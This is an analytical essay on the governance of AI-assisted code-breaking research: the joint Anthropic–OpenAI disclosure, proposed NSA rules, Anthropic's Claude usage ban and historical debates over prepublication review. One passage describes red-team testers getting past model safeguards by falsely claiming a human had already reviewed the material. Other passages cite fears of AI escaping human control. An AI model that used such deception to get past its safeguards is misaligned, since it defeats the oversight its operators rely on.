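Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update to a single product would remove them. They do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

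The companies confirmed that the government's December 2 announcement had referred to their discoveries. They did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates they found the weaknesses. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

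Withholding the dates makes the earlier reports harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how long the companies took to inform the government, or whether Anthropic made its discovery before or after its reported pause in October.

In their statement, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". This is the best evidence that officials helped to decide what the public would learn about AI research by private companies. The companies mentioned none of the usual routes to prepublication review there, such as a contract, a clearance or a secrecy order.

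However, the statement does not say that the officials consulted could veto a disclosure, or what would have happened if they and the companies had disagreed. The companies may simply have thought that publishing a working attack would be reckless. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the people who can fix it time to do so, whether or not a government asks them to.

The statement argues that companies should test their models' code-breaking ability because early discovery gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It does not mention a pause, and its argument is in tension with reports that both companies had already stopped such research at the NSA's request. On November 30, during its reported pause, Anthropic also published papers on a different kind of cryptography, based on lattices. It may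 have finished that research before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on ciphers now in wide use.

The administration did not dispute the companies' account. The White House shared the statement on X, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential".

### The rules under consideration

On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing lasting restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. According to the report in The Jerusalem Post, these would include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Private-sector employees often need a clearance to work on government projects, but the government has rarely demanded one for theoretical science.

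A clearance rule would affect who can do the research as well as what they can publish. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many mathematicians and engineers from abroad. A company might have to take foreign researchers off projects they had started. Researchers who did get clearances might then have to submit their later papers for government review.

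The NSA was also considering steps to limit how far commercial users of AI could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Such limits would affect people who had never dealt with the agency, including academics who pay for a chatbot.

The remaining proposal, which comes closest to prepublication review, would give the NSA a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. Its effect would depend on whether a company only had to notify the NSA before publishing or also had to wait for an answer. If it had to wait, the agency could delay a paper indefinitely unless the rule set a deadline. Someone would also have to decide which findings were "significant", and a company might not know that a small mathematical result mattered until an NSA specialist had read it.

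Reuters could not establish the rules' legal form, enforcer or scope. The legal form matters a great deal:

- A company could withdraw from a voluntary agreement, though it might hesitate to offend an agency that also helps decide how the government treats its models.
- Officials could put the rules into federal contracts, but these would bind only companies that wanted the government's business.
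- A binding rule for the whole industry would need a basis in law. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the export of American cryptography.

The scope is just as uncertain. If the rules covered only the three companies that reportedly paused, a professor could still search for attacks by running a downloadable model on a university computer. If they covered everyone who used AI for cryptography, they would apply to much of the academic field. Reuters said that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

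Sam Altman of OpenAI has come closest to confirming the government's role on the record. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he said that questions such as "who sees what when" were for the government to decide, and that the government had correctly reached the same conclusion. The remark suggests that officials had already claimed some authority over code-breaking research, but it does not confirm any of the three proposals.

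### The NSA's reply

The NSA responded to the reports on December 8 by denying that it was slowing down technology. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people". It added that the collaboration would let American companies develop the technology securely and "at full speed".

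The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The statement also did not address the three proposed rules. The NSA did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for further comment, The Straits Times reported.

The denial is therefore so broad that it is weaker than it first appears. The NSA could have asked three companies to stop work on one kind of mathematics and still say that it was not slowing down technology in general. The agency's explanation also fits the reported pause quite well, since officials' fear of foreign theft was supposedly a reason for the request. The phrase "at full speed" is harder to reconcile with a standstill at Google, unless the NSA considers code-breaking a separate matter.

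The lack of a clear denial from the NSA is only modest evidence that the reports are right. The agency could easily have written one if nobody had asked for a pause, but it rarely discusses its work in public. After the statement came out, Reuters still described the rules as "potential", and the NSA had not said whether or when the companies could resume their research.

### Anthropic's ban on developing attacks with Claude

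On the same day, Anthropic announced its ban on using its Claude models to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* also bars customers from using the models to improve existing methods or to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography depends.

The company enforces this with automatic safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, on their post-quantum replacements and on the design of secure communication protocols. They apply to every customer, including security professionals vetted through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

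Customers can still ask Claude to add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptographic code or replace an outdated cipher. Such work usually fixes a mistake in how a product uses a sound cipher. For example, Claude should help a company fix software that generates predictable keys, but it should refuse to look for a new way to recover properly generated keys.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on Opus. Because cryptographers make up a tiny share of Claude's users, the ban could block most of a specialist's work and still barely change that figure. Anthropic gave no figure for Fable or Mythos.

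The company admits that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory and computational complexity. Some of this overblocking is hard to avoid because cryptographers test a new cipher by trying to break it. The ban also covers attacks on the post-quantum ciphers that the NSA wants everyone to adopt, so outside researchers can't use Claude to look for new weaknesses in these ciphers before they are widely used.

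Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the change by saying that AI was improving rapidly in mathematics and cryptography and that "our safeguards need to keep pace", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*. The ban resembles the limits on commercial users that the NSA was reportedly considering, but Anthropic did not mention the agency in its announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised stronger safeguards in the December 5 statement.

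### A restriction on the tool, not the paper

Anthropic's ban is a condition of using its product, so a customer who breaks it might lose their account but would not commit a crime by publishing the result. Mathematicians who find an attack by hand or with another company's model can post it without telling Anthropic, and researchers who made a discovery with Claude before December 8 can still write it up.

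The ban may still reduce the number of papers. Suppose a graduate student suspects that a common cipher has a hidden pattern and asks Claude to help find out whether it allows an attack. Claude's safeguards may block the request before either of them knows the answer. The student might turn to another model, spend a year on the problem or give up. If the student gives up, there would be no manuscript to review, and the public would not know that the research had been abandoned.

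Prepublication reviewers read a finished text and can ask for the removal of one paragraph, and the author can appeal. An automatic safeguard has to classify a request from a few lines of conversation, even though the same calculation might be used for an attack, a new cipher or a theorem in pure mathematics. Customers can report what they think are mistakes, but Anthropic does not promise them a decision or an appeal.

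Anthropic can't restrict a rival's model or one that someone has already downloaded. Its ban will probably have the most effect on researchers who depend on Claude or can't afford the computing power to run a strong model themselves.

### Testing agreements and models held back

Officials can also affect research by holding back a new model. CAISI's testing, done by agreement with AI companies, can change a product before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers got past the company's early safeguards, in one case by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic then fixed the weakness.

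The agreements also give companies and officials a regular reason to talk. The companies reportedly told CAISI and one other body about their progress in code-breaking. If a new model successfully attacks a cipher during testing, the government may learn of the result before anyone starts writing a paper.

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not say what legal power officials had used to hold back several unnamed models, or whether cryptography was the reason.

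The suspension that the Congressional Research Service mentioned may be that of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored access to the model on July 1 after a 19-day suspension, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), an automated news summary. The summary links the suspension to a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards, and to export controls enforced by the Commerce Department. If this is the same suspension, it shows that officials can withdraw a model that customers are already using, but it had no obvious connection to code-breaking.

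Holding back a model strong in mathematics could affect more research than blocking a paper, because the model might help thousands of people produce their own findings. But the effect would last only a few months if another company then released a similar model, and it would not stop the developer from publishing what its own staff had found.

The public can't easily judge how officials use this influence. The White House shared its voluntary testing framework only with participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that the government's evaluations are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the government to make testing of advanced models mandatory, according to Grubbs.

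## The case for publishing without government review

Supporters of open publication want officials to classify the few government research results that need secrecy and leave authors free to publish the rest. This has long been the policy for federally funded fundamental research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*.

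Supporters of this position object to the government having a general right to read papers before publication or to stop them. Several of them accept that an author should sometimes wait before posting a dangerous finding.

### The Corson panel

In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials believed that the Soviet military was gaining from American science, and some called for tighter controls on scientific papers and meetings. After talks with the Department of Defense in March 1982, the National Academies set up a 19-member panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The panel was to find out how much American research had helped the Soviet military and recommend where controls on scientific communication should apply. Its instructions listed cryptology and artificial intelligence among the fields it might examine.

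The Pentagon did not wait for the answer and that August had nearly 150 papers pulled from an optics conference in San Diego a few days before it began, according to Corson's *What price security?*.

The panel published its conclusions in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which NSDD-189 later cited. The conclusions are hard to dismiss as scientists arguing for their own interests, because the Department of Defense helped pay for the work, the members included a former NSA director and a former Pentagon research chief, and intelligence officials gave them secret briefings. Corson reported that the panel was unanimous.

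Officials showed the members no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss of technology to the Soviet Union. The Soviets had gained more technology by buying equipment, spying and using illegal traders.

The panel thought this was partly because published science is hard to turn into weapons. A foreign engineer who reads a paper on microchips still needs the "recipe" for making them, and people usually learn that by working beside an expert for months. This reasoning applies poorly to code-breaking, because a skilled reader may be able to program an attack on a cipher from the paper alone.

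### Security by accomplishment

The panel called its alternative to secrecy "security by accomplishment". A country that invents quickly can stay ahead of rivals even if they read everything it publishes, so it should avoid slowing its own scientists. In open research, experts everywhere can catch errors, and people in one field can borrow methods from another. The panel's main example was the transistor. Free sharing of information about it in the early 1950s helped the United States take a large lead in electronics.

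Secrecy also has practical limits. The National Academies panel observed that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, since other governments can then start their own programs with confidence. The United States revealed the basic nature of the atomic bomb by using it. Similarly, every foreign code-breaking agency learned from the NSA's warning of December 2, 2026 that AI could find weaknesses in ciphers now in use, even though the warning revealed no method.

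The panel admitted that new findings would inevitably reach American adversaries. It considered the risk acceptable because American industry and the armed forces could develop new technology faster than the Soviet Union could. China is a much stronger industrial competitor than the Soviet Union was, so anyone making this argument today has to show that the United States would still gain more from openness than China would.

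### The panel's four criteria

The panel wanted no limits on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
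- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Few fields would qualify for restrictions. Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, was moving fast but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was developing too slowly to help the Soviet Union soon. The panel's best candidate was a part of microelectronics where university research was merging with manufacturing. Corson described the general aim as "high walls around narrow areas".

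The table applies the criteria to two kinds of AI-found attack, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

| Criterion | Practical attack on a cipher in wide use | Attack that needs a very powerful quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress and quick application | Met | Progress is rapid, but application is not |
| Military use | Met | Only once such a computer exists |
| Significant near-term advantage for China | Met if important American systems still use the cipher | Not met |
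| No uncontrolled source elsewhere | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The most prominent lattice result that Anthropic published on November 30 fits the second column. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) states that using this attack against today's systems would take computing resources "of astronomical proportions". Under the panel's criteria, Anthropic was right to publish the result without restriction.

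The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are closer to the first column. They affect ciphers in current use, and reading an enemy's messages is a military application. Outsiders can't judge the third criterion without knowing how much computing power the attacks need. The fourth depends on how soon someone abroad could make the same discovery. Both companies are American, but because each found weaknesses separately, it is harder to assume that nobody else will.

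Even if an attack met all four criteria, the panel would have allowed only modest limits on unclassified work. A contract could bar citizens of certain countries from the project. It could also require the authors to send the paper to the funding agency when they sent it to a journal. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes, but it could not order them. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count such restrictions.

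Corson acknowledged that the agency would still be a powerful negotiator, because it could classify the work or cancel the contract. An author might therefore accept a "request" for fear of losing the next grant.

The 60-day plan would be difficult to use now that authors post preprints. In 1982, journals normally took long enough to publish a paper that officials could read it before it appeared. The panel also designed its terms for government-supported research, so they would not cover a company that pays for its own work.

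### Defenders need the same knowledge

To repair a system, an engineer has to understand the attack on it, for example to tell whether a longer key would help or whether the proposed replacement has the same flaw. Castro (2026) argues on this basis in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

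Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, makes a similar argument about AI models, which engineers could use to trace the consequences of a new attack and design safer ciphers. If the models refuse such requests, the people repairing the internet lose a valuable tool when they need it most. Grubbs expects large companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers to get none.

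Ciphers depend on outside criticism more than most technologies do. Many rely on a mathematical problem that seems hard, such as finding the two large prime factors of a number. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved such problems are hard in the way cryptography requires. The main evidence that a cipher is secure is that many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. That evidence is much weaker if anyone who succeeds has to keep it secret.

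Castro's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The government would have held keys that let officials read users' messages when authorized. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. His attack showed that an outsider could find a mistake that the government's own experts had missed, though it did not show that criminals could read people's messages.

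The strongest objection is that owners cannot repair some systems quickly. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, noted that some encoding equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War. The NSA was already working on codes and equipment meant to last through 2030. Civilian equipment can be slow to replace too, especially when the cipher is built into a satellite or a payment terminal. A later repair also cannot protect messages that a foreign agency has already copied. In these cases, a published method helps attackers immediately, while defenders may need years to benefit.

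How often this will happen depends partly on whether ciphers fail gradually or all at once. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic than the cryptographer Matthew Green about how well ciphers would withstand AI, because cryptographers tend to "over-engineer" them. If a cipher has a large safety margin, early attacks will only reduce that margin, and publishing them gives everyone time to switch to another cipher. But Schneier wrote in October, before the companies disclosed weaknesses in ciphers now in use. Since nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, a cipher could also fail all at once.

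Supporters of openness can answer that officials don't know who all the defenders are. Officials can brief Cloudflare and Apple, but not every hospital, small software company and volunteer who maintains free encryption code. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Democracy Now! that the government "should be providing much clearer information" about the move to newer encryption. This is a good argument for naming the affected ciphers quickly, but a weaker one for publishing a working attack, because most of those defenders only need to know what to replace.

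### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the American government's own. These jobs conflict when a researcher finds a weakness in a cipher that both Americans and foreigners use. The agency can help everyone fix the weakness, or keep quiet and keep reading foreign messages.

Wallerstein listed three fears behind the government's efforts to restrict cryptography papers: foreign governments might learn to make codes that the NSA would struggle to break, discover that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that endangered American codes. Only the third is about protecting American secrets. The first two are reasons to keep other people's encryption weak, and many of those people use the same products as Americans.

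Banisar argues in *Stopping Science* that the government has tried to limit public cryptography since the end of the Second World War to preserve its ability to monitor communications worldwide. By the early 1980s, a contractor's report for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had rejected the assumption that only soldiers and diplomats had a major need for good codes. Banks needed them for electronic payments, companies for trade secrets and institutions for confidential records. The report recommended that officials consider these benefits when deciding whether to restrict research, although meeting civilian needs might harm some intelligence practices.

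Castro cites a more recent case as evidence that the conflict is real. The NSA influenced a NIST standard for Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. Anyone who knew a hidden relationship between two numbers in the standard could predict the method's output and work out the keys. Two Microsoft researchers discovered this possibility and publicly warned of it in 2007, but NIST withdrew the method only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's work in 2013.

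Supporters of openness fear that a government right to see papers first would make this conflict worse. If an academic sent the NSA a new attack, the agency could use it against foreign targets for as long as the paper stayed secret, so it would have a reason to ask for more time. Democracy Now! reported that the restrictions on AI companies would give control of such research to the NSA and people it approves. Few outsiders could then check the agency's claim that a finding was too dangerous to publish.

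The NSA's recent behavior is some evidence against the most suspicious reading, that it only wants to keep codes weak. On December 2 it publicly told the operators of classified networks to move faster to stronger ciphers, which an agency with that aim would have had little reason to do. Still, those were the government's own networks, which the NSA has always had a duty to protect.

A supporter of review could also accept the whole argument and give the job to NIST, or to a panel of judges with technical advisers. This would reduce the conflict, but the new reviewers would probably have to ask the NSA about difficult papers. NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG shows that a civilian agency can go wrong by relying on the NSA's advice.

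Some opponents of review fear that even a voluntary system would become compulsory. In 1978, the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. Davida later served on a study group that proposed voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers. He was the only member to dissent, partly because he thought voluntary review could be a first step toward compulsory controls.

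### Researchers can leave

The Corson panel worried that restrictions would drive talented people away from the subjects that mattered most to the armed forces. Universities are especially vulnerable because their students learn by taking part in research. A professor who can't discuss a project openly may have to keep some students out of it, and ambitious students may choose a field where they can publish.

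Grubbs predicts that restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography would send some American cryptographers to European universities and others to AI companies, where they would do increasingly secret work. Young researchers from abroad would study elsewhere. The United States would then have fewer independent experts, and its rivals might have more.

This is a forecast, and a narrow review rule might affect too few papers to make many people move. Moving would also solve only some of the problems Grubbs describes. A professor in Paris would escape most American publication rules but would still be subject to Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop new attacks. Researchers already have other reasons to join AI companies, such as high pay and access to computing power, so it would be hard to tell how many left academia because of secrecy.

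### Universities and the terms of their grants

The Association of American Universities, which represents 69 research universities, makes a broader case against government control of what researchers say. In 2026 it mainly opposed the White House budget office's proposed rule on federal grants. In the association's comments to the office, Smith, Hudson and Asbury (2026) objected to "restrictions on communicating scientific findings" and to provisions that would discourage work with foreign colleagues. They also opposed limits on using grants for publication costs and journal subscriptions.

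The rule's funding powers also matter for publication, because Smith and colleagues expect the rule to let agencies end grants suddenly under vague standards. A researcher who depends on such a grant might withhold an unwelcome result even if no official had asked to read it. The association accepts that the government should oversee how universities spend federal money, but it wants clear rules based in statute.

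The government could fairly reply that researchers can still publish without its help with publication fees. That reply is less convincing as a defense of suddenly ending a laboratory's funding, because the threat of losing that funding can influence a researcher's decisions long after the government has agreed to pay for the work.

### How long an author should wait

The main critics of the NSA's reported plans accept much of the case for caution. Grubbs calls the safety concerns behind the restrictions legitimate, and Castro wants researchers to disclose flaws responsibly. Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She goes further than Grubbs and Castro, welcoming closer coordination between AI companies, national security agencies and cryptographers. She also says responsible disclosure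 is essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems.

Goldwasser distinguishes this caution from slowing the research itself, which she opposes. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. On her view, a company could delay publishing an attack while it warned the owners of vulnerable systems, but it should not stop looking for attacks. The reported pauses at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be a mistake even if every decision to withhold a method was right.

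These concessions narrow the dispute to who decides when the wait is over. Suppose a professor with no government funding finds a practical attack on payment terminals that will take five years to replace. The sixty days the Corson panel allowed for comments would be far too short. The professor could name the affected cipher at once and keep the method secret for longer, as most cryptographers might. But if the professor insisted on publishing everything, officials without a general power of review could only try to persuade the professor or seek a court order, which they would probably not get.

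Supporters of openness accept that risk because they think a government with the power to stop this professor would also use it against many harmless papers. The Corson panel accepted a similar risk with the Soviet Union, but it was counting on Americans to put new science to use faster than their rivals. In the payment terminal case, however, a thief could use the attack long before the banks could finish replacing the terminals.

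## The case for government review of the most dangerous findings

Supporters of government review argue that some findings could do so much harm so quickly that their authors should not decide alone when to publish them. Publishing too early is harder to correct than publishing too late, because nobody can take back a working attack once thousands of people have downloaded it. Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article for much the same reason.

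Supporters also doubt that authors know enough to judge the danger. A professor who breaks a cipher can estimate how much computing power the attack needs, but can't find out whether a foreign intelligence service already has the attack, which military radios still use the cipher, or who has been storing intercepted messages, hoping to read them later. Some officials may know these things but often can't explain their advice to an outsider without revealing secrets.

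Authors also bear little of the harm if they are wrong to publish. The first team to publish a famous attack may win prizes and job offers, while banks, hospitals and their customers suffer the losses. The least cautious team tends to decide whether an attack becomes public, because if five groups find it and four wait, the fifth can still publish.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a case in which secrecy probably mattered a great deal. Around 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld several papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. The physicists started withholding papers on their own initiative, however, so the example is better evidence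 for secrecy than for government review.

Supporters disagree about how many findings are dangerous enough to need government review. Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed government control over code-breaking. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would also keep some other AI capabilities out of private hands. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, have proposed restricting research that makes AI more capable.

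### Code-breaking alone

In the podcast broadcast on December 6, Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue", according to The Jerusalem Post. He treated encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. According to the fuller quotation in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, he wanted the government to decide the order in which things happen, how companies roll them out and how people verify the algorithms, as well as who may read a finding.

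Altman's position resembles the one Admiral Bobby Inman took as director of the NSA. Inman held the post from 1977 to 1981 and was widely respected in Congress (Griffin, 2026, *Bobby Ray Inman*). In *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector* (1979), he warned of a "very real and critical danger" from unrestrained public discussion of cryptology. He thought such discussion would seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications and protect its own secrets.

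The agency sought more influence over government funding of cryptographic research and the authority to classify the results of any such research, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

In the summer of 1980, NSA director Bobby Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. According to the National Academies, the NSA had decided, before the research produced any results, that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security. The NSA proposed to address the danger by changing who funded the research, and suggested that both men contact the agency about support.

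Inman became deputy director of the CIA in 1981 and widened his argument. In January 1982 he predicted a "tidal wave" of public outrage over the loss of American technology to the Soviet Union, according to a newspaper story reposted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994). He wanted scientists to consider possible harm to the nation before starting a project and again before publishing it. His examples included computer hardware and software, lasers, manufacturing methods and crop forecasts.

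That October, Inman still insisted that scientists' research had strengthened the Soviet military, according to *Ex-CIA Official Forsees New Government-Science Links* (Solomon, 1982). The Corson panel investigated this the same year and found little evidence that open publication was to blame. Inman may also have had illegal sales and spying in mind, which prepublication review would not have stopped.

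Limiting review to code-breaking has advantages because the field is small, the NSA employs people who understand it, and a criminal could use a practical attack immediately. History suggests that officials may not keep to the limit, since Inman's concerns expanded from ciphers to crop forecasts within three years of his 1979 warning. Even within code-breaking, officials would have to decide whether to review only finished attacks or also the number theory that might lead to one.

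Altman's agreement also doesn't establish legal authority over professors' papers, because OpenAI can give up only its own freedom to publish. No statute gives the NSA general power over private cryptography papers. If a law allowed court orders only against particular papers, officials would depend on authors or companies to show them the work.

### Whether the NSA would hoard weaknesses

The most serious doubt about the narrow version is critics' fear that the NSA, as the reviewer, would use its early access to new attacks for spying and delay fixes for the flaws they exploit.

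Supporters of review can argue that immediate publication gives an attack on a cipher to every intelligence service in the world on the same day, while review gives it first to the NSA, which has a duty to protect the American government's most sensitive systems. If those systems use the same cipher as everyone else, the NSA has a strong reason to get it replaced. This is less reassuring for a bank in Brazil, which the NSA has no duty to protect.

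The NSA's skill at breaking into systems also makes it useful to people who defend them. When Google found that intruders had entered some Gmail accounts and stolen intellectual property, it asked the NSA for help. The decision drew much criticism, but Landau (2015), in *Under the Radar*, considers it the sensible choice because no other government agency had the necessary expertise. A civilian reviewer without that expertise might be less tempted to exploit a finding, but could also misjudge its danger.

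Supporters can point to the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in the 1970s. Its designers at IBM had discovered a powerful method of attack and built the cipher to resist it. The NSA asked them to keep the method secret, and academics did not discover it independently until around 1990. For more than a decade, the public used a cipher that resisted an attack outsiders didn't know about. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

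The NSA reported in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the software flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The figure is also a poor guide to how the agency handles weaknesses in ciphers, because a company can often fix a software flaw with an update, while a mathematical weakness may force everyone to change systems. The agency therefore has more to gain from keeping a mathematical weakness secret, and more to lose if an enemy finds it.

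Congress could partly address the concern that the NSA would exploit attacks described in delayed papers. It could require officials who delay a paper to warn the owners of affected systems within a fixed period or let the author publish. Someone outside the NSA would still need access to its secret operations to check that it was not using the attack in the meantime.

### Reserving some capabilities for the government

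On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a wider proposal in *AI safety can't wait* (2026). He wants governments to decide which risks private companies may take, according to Tilo (2026) in *Microsoft calls for 'legal limits' on dangerous AI tools*.

*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith would bar private companies from using AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI systems build ever more capable successors with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Smith added in a television interview that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI should perhaps be in a national laboratory, not at a company such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business or Anthropic.

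The proposal would affect publication, although it concerns what companies may build and use, and the published accounts of it do not mention review of scientific papers. Staff at national laboratories must already get their papers cleared, so moving a line of research into those laboratories would bring the results under review without a new law on publishing. Mathematicians who moved with the work might also have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

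Smith compares AI to nuclear power, where governments and national laboratories do most of the advanced research and release technology for commercial use as they come to understand its safety. But the federal government controlled nuclear technology from the start and let private companies own reactors only after 1954. Companies already have the AI models, the specialists and most of the computing power, so to follow the nuclear model, officials would have to take work away from them.

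The ban on code-breaking tools would also be hard to define. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and nothing in their statement suggests that they had designed those models to break encryption. A law that covered only purpose-built tools would probably miss those models, while one that covered any model able to find such an attack might apply to every model that is good enough at mathematics.

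Smith's plan for legal authority is the most complete of the three. He wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would require government testing of the most advanced models and let officials delay or halt a release. Such a law would regulate products, which the First Amendment protects less than papers.

Smith's plan would also replace improvised controls with written ones. In June officials used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later pressed OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, according to The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). Smith complained in July of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Even someone who distrusts the government might prefer his plan to the present arrangement, because a company can challenge a written rule in court more easily than a private request.

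Smith would exempt open-weight models that are not at the frontier, since their developers may lack the resources to comply. To prevent misuse of open models, he would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. This requirement would not cover a group that ran an open model on its own computers, and a small group might need only that to search for an attack.

Smith's plan requires the most trust in the government on encryption, because it would leave the government and its laboratories with the best code-breaking tools while companies and universities went without them. Smith wants more public information about safety evaluations, but outsiders would still not know what a government laboratory had learned about a cipher.

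### Restricting research that advances AI

In the broadest version of this case, the danger is AI progress itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of this unacceptable.

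Their draft agreement would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

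Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms that leads toward superintelligence. It also restricts research that would make the agreement harder to enforce. A method for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips might fall in this category even if it did not make the model smarter.

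Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could check that researchers obey such restrictions. He leaves open exactly which research governments should ban, but he distinguishes banned research from "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring. Prepublication review applies to controlled research.

Organizations and individuals likely to do important banned research would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly be covered. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of relevant researchers, though estimates range from thousands for only technical staff at leading AI companies to tens of millions for all software engineers.

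Researchers would submit their results before publication so that officials could check that the work was not banned. This is one of 28 measures in the paper, and the table shows why Scher would not rely on any single one. He ranks 12 measures for declared organizations by priority and puts prepublication review eighth, below automated code review and full-time auditors.

| Measure | What inspectors would see | Main weakness |
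|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | Projects before they begin | It is hard to predict what research will lead to |
| Prepublication review | Results that authors want to publish | A secret project has no need to publish |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | Staff might trick the reviewing AI or keep code away from it |
| Review of training runs | The code behind large training runs | Inspectors can't check data centers they don't know about |
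| Signed assurances | Statements from at least five employees in different divisions | A well-organized group could lie |

An international technical body could do the reviews, with staff from some of the countries that had signed the agreement. Automated classifiers might speed up its decisions. Under the 2025 draft, an executive council would govern the whole agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

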